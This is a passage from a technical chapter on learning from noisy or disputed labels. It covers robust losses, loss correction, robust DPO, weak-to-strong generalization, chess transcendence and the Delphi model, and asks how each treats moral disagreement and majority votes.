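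## Whether noise-robust losses remove errors or take a majority vote

A noise-robust loss is an alternative to early stopping. It reduces the influence of wrong labels on the model, so training can run for longer. Such a loss helps to remove the error when nine in ten annotators agree and the tenth made a mistake, but when annotators split seven to three over a case, it also makes the model confidently predict the majority's label.

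### Why cross-entropy pulls hardest on unlikely labels

Let $p$ be the model's probability for the recorded verdict. The network computes $p$ from a score, the log-odds of that verdict, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$. Cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, has a slope of $-1/p$ with respect to $p$, so its gradient with respect to the score has size $1-p$. Absolute error, taken here as $1-p$, has a slope of $-1$, so its gradient has size $p(1-p)$. Cross-entropy's gradient is larger by a factor of $1/p$, which concentrates training on labels with a low probability.

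Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a loss between the two,

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}, \quad 0 < q \leq 1,$$

which approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and equals absolute error at $q = 1$. Its pull on the score is $p^q(1-p)$. They used $q = 0.7$ in most experiments.

| Probability of the recorded verdict | Cross-entropy | Generalized, $q = 0.7$ | Absolute error |
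|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.117 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.0475 |

Under cross-entropy, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.05 produces a gradient 19 times as large as one to which it assigns 0.95. When the labels are correct, this helps by concentrating training on what the model has not yet learned. When the unlikely label is wrong, it pushes the model to memorize the mistake. Under absolute error, the two labels produce gradients of equal size.

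In the promise data, once the network has learned the common rule under cross-entropy, each slip pulls on its own unique feature with strength 0.894. Under generalized cross-entropy, the probability of "wrong" settles at 0.999 instead, and a slip pulls with strength 0.007, about 130 times less. But a justified exception has the same low probability as a slip at that point, so its pull is just as weak.

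### The symmetry condition

The theory behind these losses comes from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is a constant $C$, whatever the model predicts. With two labels, a model whose loss on the correct verdict is $L$ then has a loss of $C - L$ on the other verdict. If every verdict flips with the same probability $\eta$, the expected loss on the recorded verdict is

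$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(C-L) = \eta C + (1-2\eta)L.$$

The noise adds the same constant to every model's expected loss and multiplies the differences between models by $1-2\eta$. This factor is positive when $\eta$ is below one half, so the model that does best on correct verdicts also does best on noisy ones. With $k$ labels and evenly spread errors, $\eta$ must be below $(k-1)/k$, or 90 per cent for ten labels.

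Counting mistakes is also a symmetric loss, with $C = 1$, which is why the earlier formula for disagreement had the same form. Gradient descent can't use a count, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged. Absolute error changes smoothly and is also symmetric, since its sum over the two verdicts is $(1-p) + p = 1$. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because its sum, $-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, depends on $p$. The sum is 1.39 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.62 at 0.99, so noise adds more to the loss of confident models than hesitant ones and can change which model has the lowest loss.

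Ghosh and colleagues tested the losses on images and text. One data set contained film reviews labelled positive or negative, so it had only two labels, as moral verdicts do. With 30 per cent of these labels flipped, accuracy fell from 88.1 per cent under both losses to 64.7 per cent under cross-entropy and 73.5 per cent under absolute error. On MNIST with 60 per cent of labels wrong, accuracy was 58.9 per cent under cross-entropy and 98.0 per cent under absolute error.

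The drop on film reviews is consistent with the theorem, which is about the expected loss over unlimited data. On a finite training set, a network that reproduces every recorded verdict, including the wrong ones, has zero absolute error, which is lower than the error of a network that gives every correct verdict. Ghosh and colleagues extend their result to finite data only when there are many examples relative to the model's flexibility, and a network that can fit random labels does not meet that condition. In practice, much of the benefit of a robust loss probably comes from the network fitting labeling slips more slowly.

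### Why the guarantee fails for patterned errors

The derivation assumes that every case has the same error rate. If the rate $\eta(x)$ depends on the case, the factor in front of $L$ becomes $1-2\eta(x)$. Every recorded verdict on the 5,000 narrator stories is wrong, so for those stories $\eta(x) = 1$ and the factor is $-1$. The loss on them is lowest for a model that gives the false verdict with certainty, so training with absolute error teaches the bias just as cross-entropy does.

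Milder patterns do less harm. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the error rate may vary from case to case if it stays below one half everywhere and some available model has zero loss on the correct verdicts. If the lowest achievable loss is $\rho$ instead, they can guarantee only that the trained model's loss on correct verdicts is at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1-2\eta_{\max}}$$

for two labels, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest error rate on any case. With $\rho = 0.02$ and an error rate of 40 per cent on the closest cases, the limit is 0.1, five times the best achievable loss. Since people mostly contradict themselves on close cases, this weaker guarantee is the relevant one for moral verdicts.

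*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes another family of losses, called "asymmetric", which tolerate any kind of noise as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. In the narrator stories, correct labels do not outnumber wrong ones. Toner and Storkey give the example of wolves that annotators label "dog" more often than "wolf". No loss computed only from the recorded labels can detect that such a majority is wrong.

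### The price of ignoring unlikely labels

The correct label of a hard case also starts with a low probability, so a loss that gives labelling slips a small gradient gives hard cases one too. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. Cross-entropy reached a test accuracy of 39.92 per cent after 7 epochs, while absolute error never exceeded 38.29 per cent in 2,000. With 100 classes, the correct label starts with a probability of about 0.01, which makes the gradient of absolute error about 100 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. With two verdicts, the probability starts at about 0.5 and the gradient is only halved, so absolute error should harm moral training less at the start. The harm comes later, when the model has learned the common rule and still has to learn exceptions.

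Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error. With 40 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong and the errors evenly spread, it reached 61.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.2 for cross-entropy and 9.0 for absolute error. A truncated version reached 62.6 per cent. After an initial period of ordinary training, it drops every example whose recorded label the model gives a probability of 0.5 or less, and it repeats the selection every ten epochs. If there are two possible verdicts, this rule would train the model only on verdicts that match its current answers. An isolated exception would then have no influence unless the model's answer changed for some other reason.

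*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a loss symmetric and reports promising results for a symmetric form of generalized cross-entropy. Models trained with absolute error tend to learn too little, and those trained with generalized cross-entropy still memorize some label errors, so Toner and Storkey doubt that any single loss can avoid both faults in every setting.

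### What happens to a divided public

For seven verdicts of "wrong" and three of "acceptable" on the same story, cross-entropy settles at 0.7. Let $p$ now be the probability of "wrong". Under generalized cross-entropy, the pulls balance when

$$7p^q(1-p) = 3(1-p)^q p, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At $q = 0.7$ the odds are about 16.8 to 1, so $p$ is about 0.944. The average absolute error is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, which keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1.

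| Judges who answer "wrong" | Cross-entropy | Generalized, $q = 0.7$ | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.533 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.794 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.944 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |

Training with absolute error amounts to taking a majority vote. Generalized cross-entropy gives the majority label more probability than its share of the labels, but leaves a little for the minority label. An application that reports only the likelier verdict would give the same answer under all three losses. But one that sends a case to a human when the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8 would send this case under cross-entropy and decide it without human review under the other two.

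A majority vote taken during training is also harder to undo than one taken afterwards. A developer could in principle work back from 0.944 to 0.7 if training had reached the optimum, but could not recover the original proportion from a probability of 1, which is compatible with any majority.

The result depends on how the votes are recorded. If the developer combines them into a soft label of 0.7 and penalizes the distance $|0.7-p|$, absolute error is lowest at $p=0.7$, which preserves the split. Someone who wants both slow memorization and an accurate estimate of disagreement should therefore collect several votes per case and train on the share each label receives.

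Robust losses do make verdicts more consistent. If the ten judges see ten differently worded versions, a network trained with cross-entropy can eventually memorize the three "acceptable" answers and give them confidently. Under generalized cross-entropy, the shared features give "wrong" a probability of 0.944, and the loss pulls toward each of those three answers with strength 0.126, compared with 0.7 under cross-entropy. The network is therefore likelier to answer "wrong" to every version. This is an improvement if the three judges made mistakes, but if they held a different view of family promises, the model has become consistent by excluding that view.

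### Correcting for an estimated error rate

Loss correction uses an explicit estimate of how labels go wrong instead of a general preference for majorities. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes the errors with a matrix $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability that a case whose correct label is $i$ is recorded as $j$. Forward correction multiplies the model's probabilities by this matrix before comparing them with the recorded labels. Backward correction applies the inverse of the matrix to the losses, so that the expected loss on noisy labels equals the loss on correct ones.

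With two verdicts that flip at the same rate $\varepsilon$, the forward method predicts a recorded verdict of "wrong" with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives

$$p = \frac{0.7-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the developer assumes an error rate of 10 per cent, the model learns to give the majority label a probability of 0.75. An assumed rate of 30 per cent accounts for all the minority votes as errors, so the probability becomes 1. The votes are the same in both cases, so the assumed rate alone determines how much probability the minority label keeps.

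Patrini and colleagues estimate the matrix from "perfect examples", cases whose correct label is certain. If a network trained on noisy labels gives a perfect example of a cat a 10 per cent probability of the label "dog", the method estimates that 10 per cent of cats are labelled "dog". A perfect example in morality might be an act of cruelty for fun. In the kidney studies, people contradicted themselves on 1 per cent or less of the clear cases, and correcting for a 1 per cent error rate would move the seven-to-three split only from 0.70 to 0.704. Loss correction calibrated this way would leave nearly all moral disagreement in place. It would also miss most wavering, because people waver on close cases, and the method applies the error rate from clear cases to every case with the same correct label.

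Forward correction with an estimated noise matrix can be less accurate than no correction. Zhang and Sabuncu tested it on CIFAR-100 with 40 per cent of each class relabelled as the next class. Accuracy was 70.8 per cent with the true matrix, 34.4 per cent with the estimated one, and 42.7 per cent with uncorrected cross-entropy. With two verdicts, the method needs only two error rates instead of a matrix with 10,000 entries, so estimation should be easier, but the method still assumes that those rates apply uniformly.

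### Holding a model to its early predictions

Liu and colleagues use the network's own early answers in place of an error rate. For each example they keep a target $t$, a running average of the probabilities that the model has given so far. They then add a term to cross-entropy:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1-\langle p_i,t_i\rangle\right).$$

The product $\langle p_i,t_i\rangle$ is large when the model's current probabilities match its earlier ones and both are confident. The logarithm then becomes strongly negative, so keeping the earlier prediction lowers the loss. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of this reduction.

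When there are two verdicts and the target has converged to the model's probability $p$ for "wrong", the extra term pushes the score toward "wrong" with strength $\lambda(p-0.5)$. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and the recorded verdict is "acceptable" by mistake. Cross-entropy pushes toward "acceptable" with strength 0.9, and the extra term pushes toward "wrong" with strength $0.4\lambda$, so the extra term is stronger whenever $\lambda$ is above 2.25. The term also keeps correctly labelled examples influential after the model has fitted them, when the push from cross-entropy is close to zero.

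On the seven-to-three story, the total push toward "wrong" is

$$0.7 - p + \lambda(p-0.5).$$

With $\lambda = 3$, chosen here for illustration, this is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.4. A model that starts at 0.5 therefore ends up near 1, as it would under absolute error. A model that starts at 0.35 goes to 0 and confidently answers "acceptable", although seven of the ten judges disagree. The method can therefore make a model confident in its early leaning even when the majority disagrees. In a pretrained language model, that leaning would come from its training text.

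The penalty nevertheless did best in Liu and colleagues' comparison of losses. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The second column is for CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the images in each of five classes relabelled as a similar class, such as trucks as automobiles. The third is for Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping websites. Its labels were taken from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5 per cent of them are wrong.

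| Training loss | CIFAR-10, 40% of labels wrong, evenly spread | CIFAR-10, similar classes confused | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9 | 80.1 | 69.1 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1 | 76.7 | 69.8 |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 83.3 | 83.6 | 69.8 |
| Early-learning penalty | 89.2 | 90.1 | 72.9 |

Generalized cross-entropy gained five points when the errors were evenly spread and lost three when they followed a pattern. Clothing1M, in the last column, has real errors and is the best guide to what a developer could expect from human verdicts. Generalized cross-entropy and forward correction each gained less than one point on it, and even the early-learning penalty gained only 3.8. The penalty's success with confused classes is encouraging, but the correct label was still the most common one for every class in that test.

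### Versions for preference training

Developers often train language models on comparisons instead of verdicts. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns the comparison into a probability $p$ that the chosen answer is better, based on how much the model's preference for that answer over the other has grown since this training began. It then minimizes $-\ln p$, which is cross-entropy again, so if seven annotators pick one answer and three pick the other, the probability for the first settles at 0.7. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20 to 40 per cent of comparisons to be noisy, and it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones.

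Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of allowing for a flip rate $\varepsilon$. Let $L$ be the DPO loss on the recorded preference and $L'$ the loss on its reverse:

$$\text{conservative DPO} = (1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L', \qquad \text{robust DPO} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The two losses differ only in their scaling and the sign before $\varepsilon L'$, but they move the model's confidence in opposite directions when people disagree. If people split seven to three and the assumed flip rate is 10 per cent, the model's probability for the majority label settles at 0.66 under the conservative loss and 0.75 under the robust one. At an assumed flip rate of 30 per cent, the figures are 0.58 and 1. The conservative loss makes the model less confident when the labels are in doubt. The robust loss is the backward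 correction for two labels, and it removes the share of minority labels that would be errors at the assumed flip rate.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to continue film reviews positively, after flipping 40 per cent of the comparisons. After 1,000 steps, the average score from a separate sentiment model was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO trained on correct comparisons also scored 0.99. These were ideal conditions, because the flips were random and the researchers had kept only pairs in which one answer was clearly more positive. On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with an assumed flip rate of 10 per cent, a Llama 2 model's win rate improved on its starting point by 51.2 per cent with robust DPO, 45.8 per cent with ordinary DPO and 39.2 per cent with conservative DPO.

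In theory, robust DPO also needs more data: at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO does without noise, or 25 times as many when the flip rate is 40 per cent. This analysis assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice it is tuned by cross-validation.

Later comparisons are less favourable to both methods. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30 per cent of a set of safety comparisons and found that conservative and robust DPO slowed the decline in performance, but that performance still fell a lot at the higher rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested models trained on flipped comparisons against a model trained on the original ones. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no loss from the noise. Robust DPO won between 27 and 49 per cent of the time, and conservative DPO between 26 and 44 per cent.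 Both papers propose rival methods, which creates an incentive to choose tests on which the older ones do badly.

Patterned errors cause the same trouble in preference comparisons as in verdicts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that a correction designed for random flips did well on them but lost its advantage when an attacker chose which comparisons to flip. Another method, Dr.DPO, gives more weight to easy comparisons. It was the strongest existing method in *CompassDPO*'s test with random flips, but its weighting can strengthen the errors if an attacker has flipped the easy comparisons. A bias that most judges share on easy comparisons would have the same effect without an attacker.

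Two other papers try to rely less on the assumption that noise is random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies the symmetry condition to comparisons and proves that, in this setting, noise with unequal flip rates is equivalent to noise with equal ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison. At an estimate of 0.5 the comparison has no influence, and above 0.5 the loss can train the model toward the answer the annotator rejected. This can correct a patterned error if the estimates are right, but if they are wrong, the model learns the opposite of what the annotator sincerely judged.

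*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers a hidden correct answer from their votes. It acknowledges that most such tasks are open-ended and that annotators may disagree because their preferences conflict. Like Ren's method, it may therefore treat a minority's view on moral questions as unreliable.

### What each method assumes about moral error

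| Method | Assumption about moral error |
|---|---|
| Absolute error, generalized cross-entropy | For every recognisable kind of case, the majority verdict is correct |
| Loss correction, robust DPO | Errors occur at a known rate that does not depend on the details of the case |
| Early-learning penalty | The model's early answers are more reliable than the verdicts that contradict them |
| Conservative DPO | Some verdicts are wrong, so the model should be less confident in all of them |
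| Flip probabilities for each comparison | The details of a case reveal how likely the judge was to be mistaken |

A developer can measure only some of this. One usable error rate comes from people's own contradictions, which was about 7.6 per cent per answer in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas. If that rate applied to the promise story, loss correction would move the seven-to-three split to

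$$\frac{0.7-0.076}{1-2\times 0.076} \approx 0.74.$$

On this estimate, about a quarter of the judges would usually call the act acceptable, and most of the minority's votes would reflect a settled view. A loss that pushes the probability to 1 would therefore remove much more than accidental errors. But the corrected figure still includes any stable bias.

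## Whether trained models have exceeded the labels they learned from

A model exceeds its labels if it is correct more often than they are. Testing this requires a measure that does not depend on the labels, such as the result of a chess game. Agreement with further verdicts from the same judges is not enough, because on the held-out promise stories the model with the narrator bias matched more recorded verdicts than the fully correct model did.

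A model that passes such a test may have averaged out random errors in the labels, learned the answers in pretraining, or learned a rule from the labels that holds even where some of them are wrong. Only pretraining or such a rule could help with a mistake that most judges share.

### Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data contained only each game's moves and result, not the board or the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

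The models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature, $\tau$, controls how a model picks an answer from its probabilities. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\tau = 1$ the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely answer. For a model that has learned a seven-to-three split between "wrong" and "acceptable", a temperature of 0.3 raises the probability of "wrong" from 0.7 to 0.944, the same figure that generalized cross-entropy gave with $q = 0.7$.

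Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is necessary in their idealised setting, where every expert is equally likely to label any case. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the model's probabilities equal the average of the experts' probabilities. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of expert $i$ and there are $k$ experts, a model that samples from this average scores

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\leq\; \max_i R(f_i),$$

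so it cannot beat the best of them. Picking the likeliest answer amounts to a majority vote, which can.

Suppose Anna correctly judges stories about family promises, Ben correctly judges stories about work, and Clara correctly judges stories about strangers, but each tosses a coin on the other two kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, each judge is right two thirds of the time. For every story, the probability of a correct verdict, averaged across the judges, is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 2/3$. A model that samples from these averaged probabilities is also right two thirds of the time, but a model that picks the likelier verdict is always right.

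The vote works because the judges err on different stories and in both directions. If Anna and Ben both excuse any promise-breaker who tells the story and Clara does not, the false verdict has a probability of 2/3 on those stories. Sampling would give the correct verdict a third of the time, but the vote would never give it. A low temperature therefore removes errors that vary between judges but makes errors that most judges share more frequent.

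In chess, a weak player may play reasonably well and then blunder at an important moment, and different players blunder in different ways. Consistent with this, in positions from games against Stockfish's easiest level, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6. Most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the model could not have found the most common move in each by counting. It must have combined moves from similar positions, much as the networks trained on noisy digits combined labels from similar images.

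The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relation does not hold between 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, moves varied less in the data with the higher rating cut-off, at least in positions that occurred often enough to measure. But all three models reached ratings near 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this size that plays without seeing the board. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

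A simulation in the same paper more closely resembles a set of verdicts with one label per case. Five artificial experts each used a distorted copy of the correct rule, and for each of 10,000 examples, one expert chosen at random supplied the label. A linear model trained on these labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

These experiments are good evidence that models can average out varied errors. Zhang and colleagues say they found only the removal of errors, and no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

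### Strong models trained by weaker ones

A model can also bring knowledge of its own. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on the correct labels for half of a data set and had it label the other half, with mistakes. They then trained a larger model on those labels and tested it against the correct ones. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, and reported

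$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered more than 40 per cent when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, and almost nothing when it was much weaker. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, which is the task most like training on human judgements.

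Part of the explanation is that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. A student that corrected every mistake would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, and the students often agreed noticeably more than that. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing individual labels.

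Early stopping helped, but most of the gain required correct labels, which a developer would not normally have. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end did. Stopping when agreement with the supervisor's held-out labels peaked recovered only about 5 points more than training to the end. In Toner and Storkey's tests with artificial noise, noisy labels were usually good enough to choose the stopping point. The language-task results are a better guide to patterned errors, and they support the worry that held-out verdicts favour a model that has learned the judges' mistakes.

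Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity and trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting smaller models' errors from little data. Their tests with artificial supervisors suggest that students improve more on their labels when the errors are hard to imitate. This fits Krestnikov's finding that a fixed rule for errors matters only if the model can learn it.

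Human errors may be easier for a large language model to imitate than a small model's errors. The large model was trained on a great deal of human moral opinion, so it may already represent people's tendency to side with whoever tells the story. Burns and colleagues make the same general point about future models, which they expect to be very good at predicting what people will say, and conclude that their set-up may make the problem look easier than it is.

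### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

The best results on the language tasks came from an additional loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. It replaces the supervisor's label with the mixture

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{supervisor's probability} + \alpha\times\text{student's own answer},$$

in which the student's own answer counts as 0 or 1. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

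For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose steadily from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, the target always favours the student's answer. For example, if the supervisor is certain that an act is wrong and the student answers "acceptable", the target for "wrong" at $\alpha = 0.75$ is only 0.25. The labels can therefore outweigh the student's answer in the target only during roughly the first 13 per cent of training. After that, the method, like Liu and colleagues' early-learning penalty, depends on the student leaning towards the right answer.

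The method also requires an estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues balanced their tasks so that each answer was correct half of the time, and in each batch they counted the highest-scoring half of the examples as positive. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportion from the supervisor's labels. In the promise data, 16 per cent of the recorded verdicts are "acceptable", but only 1 per cent of the correct verdicts are. Training with the recorded proportion would push a student to label 16 per cent of the stories "acceptable", probably including the 5,000 told by the promise-breaker.

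### Knowledge that the labels did not supply

Several comparisons suggest that much of the improvement came from pretraining. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels, so they needed little training on them. On chess puzzles, some students trained by very weak supervisors beat those supervisors but did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. Comparing these students only with their labels would make the training look successful, even though it had made them worse.

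A model can do better than its training labels even if it hasn't already read the answers. In another test, a network that had first learned from unlabeled images was trained on labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and did considerably better than AlexNet. The network had presumably learned to group similar images during pretraining, so even poor labels were enough for it to name most of the groups correctly.

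Fine-tuning on flawed labels can also make this knowledge easier to extract. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to a model's internal state. Its accuracy, averaged over several tasks, was 72 per cent on the original model, 78 per cent after the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, and 82 per cent after fine-tuning on correct labels. A developer with a modest number of verified labels could try the same procedure. In the graph experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a new output layer barely helped a network whose design suited the wrong labels, so the result probably depends on whether the model already represents the correct distinction better than the mistaken one.

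Later theory also indicates that the supervisor's quality matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the weak model and the training objective. It warns against training for too long and proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. If those assumptions fail, disagreement alone is not evidence of improvement. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) separates two ways a student can improve, by correcting wrong labels and by extending what it has learned to cases the labels did not cover. Only the first is cleaning, but an overall accuracy score combines both.

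### The moral tasks among the 22

Four of the 22 language tasks came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements about short scenarios, and covered justice, deontology (duties), virtue and utilitarianism. The deontology task is close to the promise stories, since the model must judge whether an excuse is valid for a given situation or request.

These four tasks come close to testing label cleaning on moral data, because the supervisor's labels contained errors and the researchers had the original verdicts to check against. But Burns and colleagues hid the names of the data sets in their plots, so the published results don't show how well students did on the moral ones. A typical score for all 22 tasks could conceal a poor result on these four.

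The standard of correctness is also weaker for these tasks than for chess. The "correct" labels in ETHICS are people's verdicts on scenarios chosen to be clear-cut. A student that beats its small supervisor on them has come closer to human judgement than the supervisor did. It has not improved on human judgement, and no score on this test could show that it had.

### Delphi and the limits of agreement

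The same difficulty affects Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built in 2021 to judge everyday situations. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combined five data sets. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) lists them as ETHICS, the dilemmas from Scruples, social rules of thumb, short moral stories, and posts annotated for offensiveness. Three of the five drew wholly or largely on one Reddit forum. Paid online workers supplied the judgements, and in the data sets that report demographics, these workers were overwhelmingly white and American. Any bias common in that group could appear in all five data sets.

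*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reports that, in Delphi's first paper, the model matched the recorded verdict on 98.1 per cent of questions with two possible answers, about 4.3 percentage points more than human annotators did. This might look like evidence that the model had exceeded the people it learned from.

A model can agree with people's labels more often than another person does just by making fewer slips. Suppose a person's answer and a recorded label each differ from the shared verdict independently with probability $e$. They agree with probability $1 - 2e(1-e)$, so if they agree 93.8 per cent of the time, $e$ is about 3.2 per cent. A model that always gave the shared verdict would match about 96.8 per cent of the labels. Averaging out slips could therefore explain most of Delphi's advantage.

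It could not be the full explanation on these assumptions, because 98.1 per cent is above that limit. The recorded labels may have been more reliable than the human annotators in the comparison. Or Delphi may have learned regularities in how people wrote and labelled the data sets, which would raise its score without making its verdicts better. We cannot distinguish these possibilities by measuring agreement with the labels.

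Talat and colleagues argue that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce the answers its annotators would have given in a poll at the time. Their strongest objection is that an average of moral opinions is no substitute for ethics, which people continually revise through debate and dissent. They add that a Delphi output such as "you shouldn't" is a moral prescription as well as a description of opinion.

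The chess results qualify the claim about polls, since a model that picks the most likely answer can outperform everyone it learned from. But chess has a score that settles which answer was better. Talat and colleagues would deny that a poll, or any fixed set of verdicts, can settle this in ethics, and Delphi's accuracy does not refute their objection.

They also point out that Delphi mixes different kinds of judgement, including judgements about health. It calls drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad" and tells a pregnant woman not to drink coffee. Short descriptions also leave out context that might change the verdict. Delphi did handle some exceptions. In its creators' examples, it judged killing a bear "wrong", killing one to save your child "okay", and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child "wrong". A few chosen examples cannot show whether it had learned a rule about proportion,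 picked up the distinction in pretraining, or seen similar cases in the Norm Bank.

### Small edits that should change the verdict

A contrast set tests more directly whether a model has learned a rule. It is a set of test cases with small edits, ideally ones that change the correct answer. Fitzgerald made one by editing stories from the first 333 rows of Moral Stories, a data set in which paid writers wrote a moral and an immoral action for each social norm. He used a classifier built on RoBERTa that matched 99.55 per cent of the original test labels.

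| Edit | Correct verdict | Stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As recorded | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Changed names or genders | Unchanged | 324 | 100% |
| Irrelevant or misleading norm | Unchanged | 333 | 98.2% |
| Wording that states a verdict | Unchanged | 227 | 77.1% |
| Wording that hints at a verdict | Unchanged | 101 | 59.4% |
| Changed facts | Reversed | 188 | 51.6% |

These edits reversed the correct verdict, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored close to zero. If the tested classifier was right about nearly all of the original stories, its score of 51.6 per cent means that it changed its answer for about half of them, although the score looks like guessing and Fitzgerald treats it as a collapse in accuracy. The classifier followed 71 per cent of the 35 changes of setting but only 26 per cent of the 23 changes of object. In one change of object, a child gives her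 classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones.

The wording changes matter more for patterned errors. Calling an act moral made the classifier wrong on almost a quarter of the stories, although the events were the same. Hints caused more errors, but some hints arguably changed the facts too. For example, Fitzgerald acknowledges that throwing away "clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests there was an easy chance to donate them.

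His test is small, and he wrote and labelled the edits himself, except for the changes of names and genders, which he had ChatGPT make. RoBERTa is also a small model by current standards, and a newer one might handle far more of the edits correctly. Still, the results show that a high score on ordinary test stories can be weak evidence that a model has learned the rule. The classifier seems to have learned part of it, along with features that usually accompany a verdict in these writers' stories. The original test also offered few opportunities for cleaning, because the writers had set out to describe one moral and one immoral action, and nearly all the labels probably matched their intent.

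### Removing noisy moral labels before training

Developers can also try to clean the labels. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) did this in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, using three collections of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. Annotators had marked which moral values each text expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty, not whether an act was wrong.

They compared two ways of choosing what to remove. One removes the texts on which annotators disagree most. The other removes individual labels that differ from the labels on similar texts. If $a$ is a text's average distance from texts with the same label, and $b$ its average distance from those with the nearest other label, the label's score is

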